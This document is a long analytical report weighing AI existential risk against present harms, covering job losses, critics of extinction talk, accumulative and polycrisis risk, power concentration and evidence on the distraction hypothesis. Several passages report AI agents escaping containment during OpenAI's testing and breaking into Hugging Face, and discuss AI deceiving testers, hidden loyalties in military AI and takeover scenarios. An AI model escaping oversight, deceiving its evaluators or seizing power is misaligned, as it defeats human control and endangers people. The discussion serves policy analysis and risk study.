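The loss seems to come from reduced hiring rather than layoffs. In industries that use AI widely, the entry-level share of job postings was 3% to 8% below its 2021–26 average in the year to June 2026. In the broader economy, it hardly changed.

The researchers caution that AI may not explain the whole gap. Interest rates rose, and companies that had hired heavily during the pandemic cut back. Axios' *White-collar jobs are under pressure, but the labor market is fine* (2026) adds that some employers may be cutting costs because of what they expect AI to do. In that case, a forecast about AI would be hurting workers, whether or not it is correct.

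The size of the gap also depends on which years count as normal. *Three Million Missing Jobs*, by Burning Glass's chief economist, Levanon, extends the 2015–19 growth trend for his own grouping of office industries and finds a shortfall of roughly 3 million. The estimate can therefore double even before considering how much of the gap is due to AI.

Other researchers have compared workers more and less exposed to AI, which is a better way to isolate its effect. *Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a US Census Bureau working paper, found that initial employment fell by 5 percentage points and earnings by 13% among the most AI-exposed new graduates, partly because they moved into lower-paying sectors.

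Edlich and Slok (2026), in *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market*, looked at 321 occupations from 2015 to 2025. They used records of what people actually do with Anthropic's Claude to decide which occupations were exposed, and then compared how wages and employment changed in exposed and less exposed ones. They detected no effect on employment, but real wage growth in the exposed occupations declined by 6.7% after 2023. The decline was 10.7% for the lowest-paid quarter of workers and 24.3% for service workers, while top earners saw no significant effect. Edlich and Slok put the lost income at $28 billion a year across 5.8 million workers, or about $4,800 each. (Both work for the investment firm Apollo, and one company's chatbot is an imperfect guide to AI use across the economy.)

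The two results can both be true. If employers keep their existing staff but stop recruiting, new graduates suffer first and total employment in an occupation barely changes for a while. The wage result also gives some support to the claim that the burden falls on people with little power. White-collar workers, by contrast, are well placed to draw attention to their problems. Axios notes that they are overrepresented among the people who write and read economic news, although their core sectors account for only about 22% of American jobs.

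The case for putting present harms first loses some of its advantages when the harm is lost jobs. The cases of Adam Raine and Derek Mobley each involve an identifiable person and a defendant. But a graduate whom nobody hired usually can't tell which vacancy disappeared or why, and a company breaks no law by deciding not to advertise a job. The remedies are taxes, training and public employment, and their effects are hard to predict. Gene Sperling, a former adviser to three Democratic presidents, wants governments to use revenue from AI-driven growth to create jobs in care, education and public services rather than rely on cash payments for people who lose their work.

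Work on this harm also does not necessarily reduce AI companies' influence. According to *AI is plowing through the workplace* (Boak, 2026), RAISE US started with more than $500 million and works with four US states. Its anchor partners include Amazon, Microsoft, Anthropic and the OpenAI Foundation. Companies whose products may be reducing demand for office workers are therefore helping to shape the response.

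### Is talk of extinction just hype?

Critics who put present harms first hold very different views of AI. The linguist Emily Bender, who co-wrote "Stochastic Parrots", and the sociologist Alex Hanna of DAIR are among the most dismissive. In *The AI Con* (Bender and Hanna, 2025), they treat predictions of doom and paradise as two forms of the same sales pitch. They consider "AI" a marketing term and argue that a language model strings together plausible text without understanding it.

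The account that critics of hype give of AI's abilities is out of date. AI agents broke into Hugging Face, and whether they understood what they were doing made no difference to the company. The critics can still be right that firms oversell their products and hide the human labour behind them, but they can no longer treat a system that acts harmfully on its own as science fiction.

### AI as a normal technology

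The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a more careful argument in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). By "normal" they mean that AI will change society gradually and that people can stay in control of it. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies too, so the word doesn't mean trivial.

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish between improving AI methods, turning them into useful products and adopting those products. A laboratory can improve a model in months. A hospital that wants to use it must then test it, train staff, rearrange its work and satisfy regulators, which may take years. Factories took decades to reorganise around electric motors. Narayanan and Kapoor expect similar delays to give societies time to notice problems and respond. They also think operators can control capable systems with familiar methods, such as audits, monitoring and strict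 limits on what the systems may access, even if nobody can guarantee that the systems' goals are right.

They therefore recommend making societies more resilient, meaning better at absorbing shocks and recovering from them. They oppose confining powerful AI to a few trusted companies, because that would concentrate power and create single points of failure.

This view allows for fast progress in methods, so the fast progress in 2026 doesn't refute it. The Hugging Face attack is a bigger problem for it, because the agents escaped during a developer's own test. Slow adoption by hospitals and banks doesn't protect against an accident that happens before a product goes on sale. Adoption has also been quick in the AI industry, where speed matters most to the argument, since METR thinks AI's help with research explains most of the recent acceleration at Anthropic. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply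 that OpenAI applied ordinary security badly. That may be true, but their optimism depends on companies applying it well.

An earlier essay by Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023), *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?*, makes similar assumptions. It says that most signatories of the extinction statement probably thought runaway AI was some way off and would need a significant scientific advance. It also expects a "rogue human" using AI to do any harm that a rogue AI might do, and to do it much earlier. The Hugging Face attack and the warnings from inside Anthropic make the claim that runaway AI is some way off a much weaker reason for delay than it was in 2023, though they don't prove that existing methods lead to extinction.

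### Critics who accept the long-term risk

AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit that investigates automated decision-making, objects to letting long-term risk override everything else, though it doesn't dismiss that risk. Its position paper, *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI* (Loi, Müller and Spielkamp, 2025), accepts that work on accountability and research on long-term safety could inform each other. But it argues that this becomes impossible once one side multiplies a small probability of catastrophe by countless future generations, because no present harm can then outweigh the result.

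Like the comparison with Pascal's wager, this objection has much less force against a calculation that counts only people alive today.

Loi and colleagues also object on grounds of rights, arguing that a government that tolerates discrimination can't excuse itself by pointing to larger benefits elsewhere. Many people who accept the arithmetic would agree. But rights work better as limits on what a government may do than as a guide to its spending. They rule out the use of a biased scoring system, but a finance minister can't use them to decide how to divide ten new inspectors between an equality agency and an AI safety institute, since both protect people's rights.

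Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school, reaches a similar position with a higher opinion of the technology. He told Mills (2026), in *AI doomsday hype is "stealing all the attention" from immediate threats*, that people should obviously worry about the apocalypse, but that he had a thousand other worries about things already on their way. He wants policies that encourage employers to use AI to assist workers rather than replace them. He also calls AI "a superhuman researcher", which found errors in the sources for his latest book. His case gets stronger as AI improves, since a more capable system can disrupt more jobs. (Whether fear of extinction really does take attention from other harms is an empirical question, and Mollick offers an impression rather than data.)

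### Critics of extinction politics on the right and left

Opponents of new AI laws can also use the argument for present harms. The political writer Michael Lind thinks existing laws, with some changes, are enough. In *‘AI extinction’ is the new Covid panic* (2026), he notes that President Donald Trump and Lina Khan, who led competition enforcement under Joe Biden, had both stressed existing law that September. Trump said he would rely on the civil and criminal courts. Khan wrote that current law has no exemption for AI, but she also supported new efforts alongside enforcement, so her position differs somewhat from Lind's.

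Lind's main reason is that there is no single "AI" to regulate. Medicine, banking and defence use AI as a tool for different purposes and already have their own rules. This argument makes sense for a biased loan decision, because a banking regulator knows what a fair one looks like, but less for a general-purpose model that escapes during testing, before any sector is using it.

*The Plausible Techno-Dystopian Future* (Grossman, 2026), published in the magazine *Liberal Currents*, calls for governments to use their proven methods more forcefully. Nicholas Grossman accepts that existential risk deserves some attention but argues that harm often comes from people who overrate AI. His most serious example is an American strike on a school in Iran, which he attributes to the armed forces' overreliance on AI targeting. He also cites an insurer accused of denying claims with an error-prone model.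 These are good reasons to distrust weak systems in important jobs, but they don't show that strong systems are safe. OpenAI's failure to contain its agents looks more like a case of underrating AI.

### Evidence from old systems

A record of past harm is most useful when the source of the harm stays the same. GPT-4o, the model in the Raine case, came out in May 2024. By December 2026, OpenAI had long since released far more capable models, and lawyers were still arguing over which branch of law covers ChatGPT. A regulator who waits for a settled record will usually be regulating an old product. A 2024 ranking of AI dangers by number of documented victims would also have put attacks by autonomous agents near the bottom.

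Some evidence stays relevant for longer because it concerns companies rather than models. The Raines allege that OpenAI cut short its safety testing to release GPT-4o sooner, and the eight attorneys general make a similar complaint about OpenAI's releases in general. If a court confirms this, regulators will have learned something about how the company behaves under commercial pressure, which would still be useful when the next model is much stronger.

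### Harm that money can't repair

Lawsuits compensate victims and give companies a reason to be careful. No payment can make up for a child's death, but the threat of a lawsuit can still protect other children.

Deterrence also weakens for very large disasters. The Raines put OpenAI's value after the launch of GPT-4o at $300 billion. If a company worth that much risked causing $3 trillion of damage, it could lose at most a tenth of that amount, so the threat of a lawsuit would give it far too little reason for caution.

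Law360's *Sue To Stop AI Armageddon?* reports that lawyers doubt whether anyone could use the courts to stop an AI catastrophe before it happens. Courts are much more willing to consider an injury that has already occurred, which is one reason claims about present harms have advanced further in court than claims about existential risk.

However, people who put present harms first can seek prevention as well as compensation. The Raines also want an order requiring safeguards for minors, and a legislature can require bias tests before an employer uses hiring software. Preventive rules like these suit irreversible harm better than compensation does. A government that adopts them accepts that it may act before anyone is hurt, so the remaining disagreement is about how much evidence it needs.

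### Would institutions built for present harms help later?

Lazar and colleagues ask why anyone would trust governments to handle future AI if they won't do the hard work of handling today's AI. They want institutions that reduce existing risks and can deal with new ones as knowledge improves. Loi and colleagues likewise hope decisions made now will leave institutions "capable of facing whatever future arrives".

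The lawsuits of October 2026 give this reply some support. The attorneys general focused mainly on children and false claims of safety, but they also cited the Hugging Face attack and the danger of agents that commit computer crimes. Iowa brought a separate claim over OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents. Officials who had built a case about a consumer product extended it to a much newer danger within three months of the attack.

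But they did so after the attack, and with the help of OpenAI's own admissions. Consumer protection lawyers know how to obtain documents and question executives, which will remain useful, but they don't normally have staff who can examine an unreleased model for signs that it is deceiving its testers. To do that job, an institution built for present harms would need new expertise, early access to models and the legal power to delay a release.

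## Are existential risks and present harms separate problems?

Some researchers think governments don't have to choose between existential risks and present harms. They argue that the two have the same causes, or that today's harms could build up into a catastrophe, so a government working on one is already working on the other. Many of these connections are real, but connected dangers may still need different remedies and different people in charge, and a government has to decide which remedies to fund first.

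### The "false dichotomy"

In the *Time* essay *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, Brauner and Chan (2023) called the division between existential risks and present harms a "false dichotomy". The two academics had helped write the extinction statement and collect signatures for it, and they were answering the complaint that it distracted people from harms already under way.

They traced both kinds of danger to common causes. Developers don't know how to make AI systems do exactly what they intend, and competition rewards organisations that deploy systems without enough checks. One health-care system was supposed to direct help to the patients who needed it most, but it measured need by past spending. Because of racism, less money had been spent on black patients, so the system discriminated against them. In the Netherlands, the tax authority replaced human judgement with AI risk profiles to save effort.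 It wrongly accused tens of thousands of families of fraud and drove them into poverty by demanding large repayments.

The health-care case resembles the King Midas problem in the argument about loss of control, because the system pursued a poor substitute for what people wanted. But its owners could correct it by choosing a better measure of need. Nobody knows of a similar fix for a very capable system that resists correction. In most software failures, the system didn't do what people meant, so identifying this as the shared cause gives little guidance on how to fix either problem.

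Brauner and Chan proposed public oversight of compute and data, independent audits, human control over critical decisions, and more funding for research on safety and social effects. They also conceded that work on present harms sometimes differs from work on extinction risk.

### How smaller harms could add up to a lasting catastrophe

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) makes the bolder claim that present harms could themselves bring about an existential catastrophe. It distinguishes decisive risk from accumulative risk. A decisive catastrophe is a sudden, large-scale event, such as a superintelligent system seizing control. In an accumulative catastrophe, many smaller disruptions gradually weaken society until some trigger causes a collapse it can't recover from. Kasirzadeh compares this to climate change, where each emission seems minor but the total may do irreversible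 damage.

She illustrates accumulative risk with a story set in 2040:

1. Deepfakes and manipulative AI assistants spread so much falsehood that rational public debate becomes nearly impossible.
2. Criminals take over household devices and link them into networks powerful enough to attack electricity grids.
3. Governments use AI to watch almost everyone, and people censor themselves and lose trust in their institutions.
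4. Automation eliminates nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, while the richest 0.1% come to control more than 70% of the world's wealth.
5. An AI-driven cyberattack then blacks out grids on three continents. Markets crash, riots spread, and distrust hampers every effort to restore order.
6. Governments are too busy with their own crises to cooperate, regional conflicts grow into larger wars, and civilisation may never recover.

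The first four developments happen side by side, and none would end civilisation alone. The last step in the argument is the weakest. Civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity's prospects. Kasirzadeh considers this objection and replies that the modern world is far more tightly connected, citing COVID-19. The pandemic shows how fast a shock can spread, but it is odd evidence for permanent collapse, because the world economy recovered.

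Kasirzadeh also considers the objection that nobody could track so many interacting harms. She wants monitoring that would warn governments when the damage approached a critical threshold, but she doesn't say where that threshold lies, which is what a regulator would most need to know. She sees no inherent reason to think the accumulative path less plausible than the decisive one. That seems fair, but it is only weak support for the accumulative path, since both are long chains of conjecture.

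The idea of slow ruin is older than this debate. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), on how people might lose influence as AI spreads, notes that Bostrom described slow existential risks, or "whimpers", in 2002. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) applied the accumulative idea to everyday conversations with AI. Harm may build up over many exchanges even if no single one clearly breaks a rule, so testing one answer at a time could miss it. The Raines describe something similar in one boy's life, but that is very far from the end of civilisation, and the paper presents its own scenario as an illustration, not evidence.

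### How current AI could make other dangers worse

Present harms from AI could threaten human survival even if AI is not the final cause of a catastrophe. They could act as existential risk factors, which make an existential catastrophe more likely or leave people less able to respond to one. The usual example of a risk factor is a war between great powers, which might not end humanity itself but could push the countries involved to use nuclear or biological weapons.

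*Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen, 2022) argues that AI can work in the same way even without hypothetical future abilities. Rivalry over AI could make war between countries more likely and tempt developers to skip safety work. Algorithms that promote angry or misleading posts could make people less willing to accept vaccines in the next pandemic and make it harder for politicians to agree on climate policy. Surveillance could help a repressive government entrench itself permanently, which would itself be an existential catastrophe.

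Under this account, an expected-value calculation can include a present harm. Suppose an engineered pandemic had a 1% chance of killing everyone in the next ten years, and online falsehoods raised that to 1.1%. A policy that removed the falsehoods' effect would save 8 million lives in expectation, as many as a policy that cut the risk of AI causing extinction from 10% to 9.9%.

But those inputs are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen draw arrows from current AI to nuclear war, pandemics and climate change, but they don't estimate how strong each effect is. They also say little about AI's benefits, so we can't tell from their account whether AI has raised or lowered the total risk.

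### The polycrisis

In *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, the Oxford philosopher Adam Bales (2025) breaks the danger from interacting harms into three claims: AI will cause several distinct harms, their interaction will make the total much worse than the sum of the parts, and the total will be large enough to cause or amount to an existential catastrophe.

The WannaCry cyberattack cost Britain's National Health Service £92 million. If a similar attack happened during a pandemic, when hospitals had no spare beds and disinformation had led many patients to ignore official advice, the combined damage could far exceed what the attack and the disinformation would have done separately.

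Bales's main explanation is that some harms weaken a society's ability to deal with others. Unemployment and inequality may breed unrest, which weakens the state. Repeated emergencies use up money, staff and eventually people's patience. People who can pay for private hospitals and gated communities have less reason to fix public problems. Disinformation makes it harder to agree on what the problems are.

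A society in that condition might let a few people gather extreme power, or hand so many decisions to competing AI systems that nobody remained in control. An AI takeover would also be easier, because officials might not recognise the danger in time or agree on a response. Present harms could therefore raise the risk of a decisive catastrophe as well as an accumulative one.

Bales starts from assumptions that many sceptics of AI takeover could accept: power remains divided among many people and institutions, change is slow enough for people to follow, and no AI agent pursues a goal without limit. The recent acceleration that METR found at Anthropic somewhat weakens the assumption about speed. The harms are becoming more plausible. When Bales finished the paper in February 2025, he called the hacking abilities of language models "rudimentary", and the Hugging Face break-in came 17 months later.

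Bales claims only that a polycrisis is plausible enough to study, and he deliberately focuses on what could go wrong. Harms can also offset one another, for example when a dramatic accident leads to better regulation. Something like this followed the Hugging Face attack, when OpenAI said it would slow model development and Iowa sued over OpenAI's testing of agents. The polycrisis model depends on crises weakening the response more often than they strengthen it, and Bales doesn't show that they do.

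### Concentration of power

People on both sides worry about concentration of power. Gebru and colleagues listed it among the present harms in their reply to the pause letter. *If You Think Your Product Could Wipe Out Humanity, It Shouldn’t Exist*, published in the left-wing magazine *Current Affairs*, objects to giving private companies such power over the future, whether or not extinction follows. On the other side, the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours ranks AI takeover first among the world's most pressing problems and also includes extreme concentration of power among them.

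Stead and Hobbs, in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, set three conditions for power concentration to count as extreme. AI must help one actor or a small group gain power, they must use it to severely disempower most people, and the arrangement must become so entrenched that nobody can meaningfully challenge or reverse it. The third condition connects present harms to existential risk, because a monopoly is a present harm while a court can break it up, but would be an existential catastrophe if no court, voter or rival could ever challenge it.

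80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration*, by the researcher Rose Hadshar, describes three routes to such concentration: power grabs, economic dominance and weakened public understanding. These could reinforce one another, since controlling information can help a group become rich, and wealth can help it seize power.

The evidence for AI-enabled power grabs is mostly indirect. Coups have usually depended on soldiers, who can refuse orders. Military AI systems might not refuse if somebody trained them to obey a particular leader rather than the law, gave them a hidden loyalty, or hacked many of them at once. There is a little historical support, because a few battalions have sometimes taken over a country by persuading other forces not to intervene. But mature democracies almost never suffer coups, and Hadshar's scenarios of AI-enabled ones are hypothetical. The Hugging Face attack makes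 hacking a more believable method, although it was a break-in at a company rather than a takeover of an army.

There is better evidence for the early stages of economic dominance. According to Stead and Hobbs, Nvidia's chips made up 83% of the AI chip market by value in the first quarter of 2026. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes about 90% of the world's most advanced semiconductors, and Amazon, Microsoft and Google control over two-thirds of global AI compute. Hadshar worries that automation could eventually make AI companies, rather than workers, the main source of tax revenue, which would give governments less reason to look after their citizens. The wage losses that Edlich and Slok found are consistent with the early stages of this process, but they are far from a collapse in the value of human work. A large share of the chip market doesn't amount to political control either. No company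 yet earns 1% of world GDP, and 80,000 Hours calls the economic scenarios "quite speculative".

Weakened public understanding matters because people can't resist a change they don't notice. Companies might hide what their best systems can do, AI advisers might favour the firms that built them, and lobbyists might use AI to target each legislator individually. 80,000 Hours considers this the least-studied route. Bales cites experiments in which AI-written text was roughly as persuasive as human-written text, but adds that disinformation campaigns have plausibly had little effect on election results so far. Secrecy is easier to document. Anthropic's redactions from METR's assessment leave voters and legislators with less information about a technology that may soon affect them a great deal, though the redactions don't suggest a plot to seize power.

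### Why shared causes don't produce shared remedies

People who agree that concentrated power is dangerous may still disagree about who should have less of it. Hadshar acknowledges that stronger government oversight could stop company executives from seizing power but make it easier for officials to do so. Concentration could also reduce other risks. A single AI developer would have no rival to race against, and fewer people would have access to systems that could help make biological weapons. Someone who mainly fears losing control of AI might therefore accept one closely supervised project, while a person more worried about tyranny would want several independent ones.

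80,000 Hours replies that regulation and international agreements could manage the other risks without a monopoly, and that some measures reduce several dangers at once. Audits for hidden loyalties, for instance, make it harder for people or AI systems to tamper with a model's goals.

Technical safeguards can conflict too. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) cites research in which methods for reducing toxic speech made language models more biased against marginalised groups. It also cites a proof that a system that both protects privacy and resists attack is harder to build than one that does either alone. Open models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, cause a similar disagreement because they make misuse easier but leave people less dependent on a few companies.

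Kasirzadeh herself proposes different institutions for her two types of existential risk. For decisive risk, she wants central control and international monitoring, similar to the rules against the spread of nuclear weapons. For accumulative risk, she wants a network of bodies that watch particular sectors and share data, somewhat like financial regulators. She thinks governments can combine the two systems. They probably can, but they would have to pay for both and decide which could overrule the other.

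### Limited money and separate experts

A government can know that two harms are connected and still not know where extra money would do the most good. Bales suggests starting with limits on concentrated power and protection for people's ability to think and act together. Both could help against many dangers, though he offers these suggestions as conjectures.

The AI safety and AI ethics researchers who would have to cooperate seldom do so now. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, examined 6,442 papers on AI safety, which includes work on existential risk, and AI ethics, which concentrates on present harms. They found that 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one community, and that 5% of papers accounted for more than 85% of the links between the two. However, about half of the researchers with at least two papers had written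 on themes from both fields.

Roytburg and Miller suggest that the gap exists because critics of safety research think it takes resources from people whom AI is already hurting, and because engineers often find calls for "justice" too vague to build into a system.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (who also works at Google DeepMind) studied the content of papers rather than patterns of co-authorship. They used an OpenAI model to classify 3,555 papers, checked 272 of the results themselves, and judged that 95.4% of the papers did not engage substantively with the other field. Only 59 papers seriously tried to join the two sets of concerns. The 95.4% figure measures separation rather than hostility, since a narrow paper on a software fault would count as disengaged even if its author had no objection to the other field.

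Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also found a promising subject for joint work. Among the papers that engaged with the other field, about three-quarters from each side discussed what it takes to show that an AI system is safe. Better tests could help a regulator examine models for both bias and deception. But Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh deliberately set aside cases where the two fields' goals might be incompatible, which are the cases where a government would have to choose between them.

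### When every harm becomes existential

A broad enough definition of existential risk can include any harm. One could argue that biased hiring software adds to inequality, which breeds distrust and weakens the state, and that a weak state may mishandle the next pandemic. A similar argument could be made about spam. A definition this broad is useless for setting priorities, and it would let any ministry claim the urgency, and perhaps the powers, that go with a threat to survival.

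It could also demean people who are already suffering. Derek Mobley's complaint about Workday deserves a hearing in its own right, because if the software did discriminate against him, that would be wrong even if there were no existential risks.

Kasirzadeh replies that not every social harm has existential implications, and she limits her scenario to harms that could seriously damage whole systems. Even without a threshold, a government could ask anyone who calls a harm existential to explain which vital system it weakens, which other danger it makes worse, and why people couldn't repair the damage later. The first two questions are easy to answer for AI-assisted attacks on power grids, but the first is hard to answer for biased hiring software. The third has no good answer for most present harms. The strongest case for irreparable damage is entrenched concentration of power, because whoever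 holds the power can stop everyone else from undoing the damage.

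## Does talk of extinction draw attention away from present harms?

*Nature*'s editors and Ethan Mollick are among many critics who think that fear of extinction draws attention away from people whom AI is already hurting. This claim, the distraction hypothesis, sounds plausible because attention is limited. But talk of extinction could also draw attention away from subjects unrelated to AI, or make people more worried about AI in general.

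The hypothesis combines four claims: that warnings of extinction make the public less concerned about present harms, draw researchers away from them, divert money from them, and push them off the policy agenda. Any of these could be true while the others are false. Only the claim about the public has been properly tested experimentally.

### Public concern

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments from 2024, with 3,000 Americans in February, 3,000 people in May (half of them British) and 4,800 Americans in June. One group read five headlines about existential risks from AI, each with a few opening lines. Other groups read about immediate harms or about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that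 differences in tone would not affect the answers.

Participants in Study 1 then rated how likely AI was to cause, or be capable of causing, various problems. Hoes and Gilardi realised that this question might mix up how probable a harm was with how bad it would be, so in Study 2 they asked about likelihood and impact separately. In Study 3 they used all three measures. They had registered 69 hypotheses in advance across the three studies, which made it harder to pick out convenient results afterwards.

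The table gives the estimated effect of reading the existential headlines. The figures in brackets are p-values, adjusted for the number of hypotheses tested. By convention, a value below 0.05 counts as statistically significant.

| What people rated | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1–5) | +0.28 (below 0.01) | not asked | +0.25 (0.01) |
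| The same (1–10) | not asked | not asked | +0.31 (0.25) |
| AI's capability to cause present harms (1–5) | +0.18 (below 0.01) | not asked | +0.12 (0.22) |
| The same (1–10) | not asked | not asked | +0.14 (0.56) |
| Likelihood of present harms (1–10) | not asked | +0.36 (0.37) | +0.07 (0.71) |
| Impact of present harms (1–10) | not asked | −0.42 (0.051) | +0.11 (0.67) |

The headlines made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe, but they generally did not make people take present harms less seriously. Six of the seven estimates for present harms are positive, though only one is statistically significant.

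The one negative estimate is the best evidence for distraction. In Study 2, people who had read about existential risk rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower, which is a little under 5% of the length of the scale. The result just missed significance after adjustment and would easily have passed without it. It is also the pattern a critic would predict, since job loss may look less serious beside the end of the world. But when Hoes and Gilardi asked a larger sample the same question in Study 3, the fall did not recur. It was probably chance. (Study 3 included no British participants, however, so a small effect in Britain remains possible.)

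Even with more participants, the experiments would also be a limited test of the distraction hypothesis, which is about years of coverage and choices between dangers. People read five headlines once and rated each danger separately, so they could rate them all highly. In a University of Zurich statement, Hoes was more cautious than her paper's title, saying only that discussion of long-term risks does "not automatically" come at the expense of present ones.

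Other surveys also suggest that people can keep both dangers in mind. Gruetzemacher, Pilditch and colleagues surveyed 400 registered American voters and 120 AI researchers for *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* (2024). Both groups thought existential outcomes were much less likely than economic or ethical harms, but more damaging if they happened.

Existential risk ranked last of six themes when *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested 18 messages about AI on 1,063 Americans in October 2025. Jobs ranked first and children second, ahead of weapons of mass destruction, inequality and mental health. The study aimed to find out what would make people sign a petition or contact a representative. Each person answered 15 questions, picking the most and least compelling of four messages each time. Existential risk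 was the worst or second-worst theme for most groups, though it came fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

Trippenbach and colleagues work for campaigning organisations, including the Seismic Foundation, and wanted to know which messages to use. They take extinction seriously, and they plan to mobilise people over jobs and children to create demand for rules that would also reduce the graver risks. If this worked, concern about present harms would help put existential risk on the agenda, the opposite of what the distraction hypothesis predicts. However, the test measured what people found persuasive, not what they did afterwards, and a message that comes last of six can still have some effect.

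Extinction also gets less press coverage than critics of extinction talk imply. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025), an analysis of news from around the world, found existential risks in 7.24% of the sampled articles, compared with 32.9% for legal and rights-related risks. According to Trippenbach and colleagues, few people searched online for "AI extinction" even after the pause letter and the extinction statement. Searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero until late August 2025, when newspapers reported on suicides linked to chatbots.

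All of this evidence predates the warnings from Anthropic's staff in September 2026. Since then, fear for human survival has become hard to dismiss as a minority worry. Our World in Data's *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI* (2026) includes a Quinnipiac poll from that month in which 73% were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) puts that share at 64% of American adults, including majorities of both parties. Neither question made people choose between dangers, so the polls can't show whether concern about survival had displaced other concerns. Researchers could now repeat Hoes and Gilardi's experiment with real headlines that are more alarming than the ones it used.

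### Research

Critics also fear that existential risk attracts researchers who would otherwise study bias or surveillance. Roytburg and Miller call the result "deferred justice", in which fairness has to wait until someone has dealt with a speculative catastrophe. But their study measures co-authorship, so it doesn't show whether anyone has lost out.

They began with 102,329 papers from twelve conferences held between 2020 and 2025, and used keywords and a language model to select those on AI safety or AI ethics. Papers that matched only safety keywords counted as safety, those that matched only ethics keywords as ethics, and those that matched both as mixed. The two fields were almost the same size, with 2,874 safety papers, 2,959 ethics papers and 609 mixed ones.

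In the study, 83.1% of co-authorship links were between authors in the same field, far above the 50% or so expected if two groups of similar size paired at random. But 51% of authors with at least two papers had written on both sets of themes, which is hard to reconcile with such a deep divide.

The other published percentages suggest an explanation. Of safety researchers' links, 73.5% were with other safety researchers, and the figure for ethics researchers was 68.2%. Suppose that every link in the calculation was within safety, within ethics or between the two. Then for every 100 links across the divide there would be about 277 within safety and 214 within ethics. Those 491 internal links are 83.1% of the total of 591, which matches the published figure. It therefore looks as if the calculation either left out the links of mixed authors or assigned each of those authors to one side. In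 both cases the 83.1% would understate how many people connect the fields. (The 51% may overstate it, because a single keyword from the other list was enough to make an author mixed.)

Two fields can be separate without one crowding out the other. Chemists and historians, for example, rarely write papers together but don't compete for the same jobs. Showing crowding out would require evidence that researchers left ethics for safety, or that ethics grew more slowly than it otherwise would have. Roytburg and Miller decline to judge whether the distraction argument is right. The similar totals are mild evidence that safety had not swamped ethics by 2025, although the study leaves out journals, preprints and companies' technical reports.

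Experts' own worries don't divide neatly between extinction and present harms either. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked 272 experts which three of 24 kinds of risk concerned them most for 2025 to 2030. The most common choice, weapons and cyberattacks, was picked by only 26.8%, followed by centralisation of power at 23.5% and disinformation at 22.1%.

### Money

The best-known organisations working on present harms did not find it harder to raise funds after the spring of 2023, as they should have if talk of extinction had taken money from such work. In 2021 the Ford Foundation, an American charity, gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, $570,000 over five years. In August 2023 it gave the League $1.33 million over three years, almost four times as much per year. It gave Gebru's institute, DAIR, $1 million over three years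 in 2021 and $1.1 million over two years in August 2023. That November, ten American philanthropies announced that they would spend more than $200 million on work of this kind, though they didn't say how quickly.

These grants rule out a sudden collapse in funding, but not much more. Foundations can take months to approve a grant, so some decisions may have been under way before the pause letter. Ford funds social justice work, so it was never likely to move its grants to research on superintelligence. Donors and government research agencies that fund both kinds of work would be a better test, but nobody has published a full account of their spending before and after 2023.

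More recently, funders have also supported work on at least one present harm, job loss, through RAISE US. This too is weak evidence about the hypothesis, because RAISE US's backers might have given even more if nobody had mentioned extinction.

Critics also claim that talk of doom attracts investors by making AI look powerful. Swoboda and colleagues note that investment in generative AI rose almost eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, but they think the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for both the investment and the fear. That is probably right for 2023, but it doesn't settle whether some companies have gained from such warnings since.

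### The policy agenda

The claim about the policy agenda matters most for power, because officials can't enforce rules that lawmakers haven't had time to write. For each supposed effect of extinction talk, such as politicians concentrating on future AI, Swoboda and colleagues ask whether the effect exists, whether extinction talk caused it, and whether it would lead to neglect of present harms. They conclude that the argument that extinction talk distracts from present harms is largely unsupported, but accept that there may be some trade-offs. For instance, a government worried about bias might focus on cleaning the data that companies use to train models, which might do nothing to prevent an AI takeover.

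Their main American examples come from 2023 and 2024. President Biden's executive order on AI, issued just before the Bletchley summit, covered bias, fraud, disinformation and job displacement as well as the safety of advanced models. In California, Governor Gavin Newsom signed several bills on deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risk. The second example is weaker now, because California enacted SB 53, a law on catastrophic risk, a year later. The question is now whether legislators dropped any other work to address that risk.

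Talk of extinction does not seem to have drawn attention away from present harms in the US states. Future of Privacy Forum's *The State of State AI* (2025) sorts the state AI bills of 2025 by subject. Frontier and foundation models accounted for 2.9% and AI safety for 5.4%, compared with 11.7% for automated decisions and other high-risk uses, 9.6% for employment and 8.8% for health.

Work on present harms continued in 2026. *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (Babwah Brennen, 2026) counted more than 100 new state AI laws by 1 July. According to Engine's *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026*, legislators in 34 states introduced close to 100 bills on chatbots, and at least a dozen became law. Illinois, meanwhile, became only the third state to pass a frontier safety law. The number of bills is a crude measure of attention, since one law requiring audits of the largest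 AI companies may take more of a legislature's time than several short bills on chatbots. Still, a surge of chatbot bills would be unlikely if talk of extinction were crowding out present harms.

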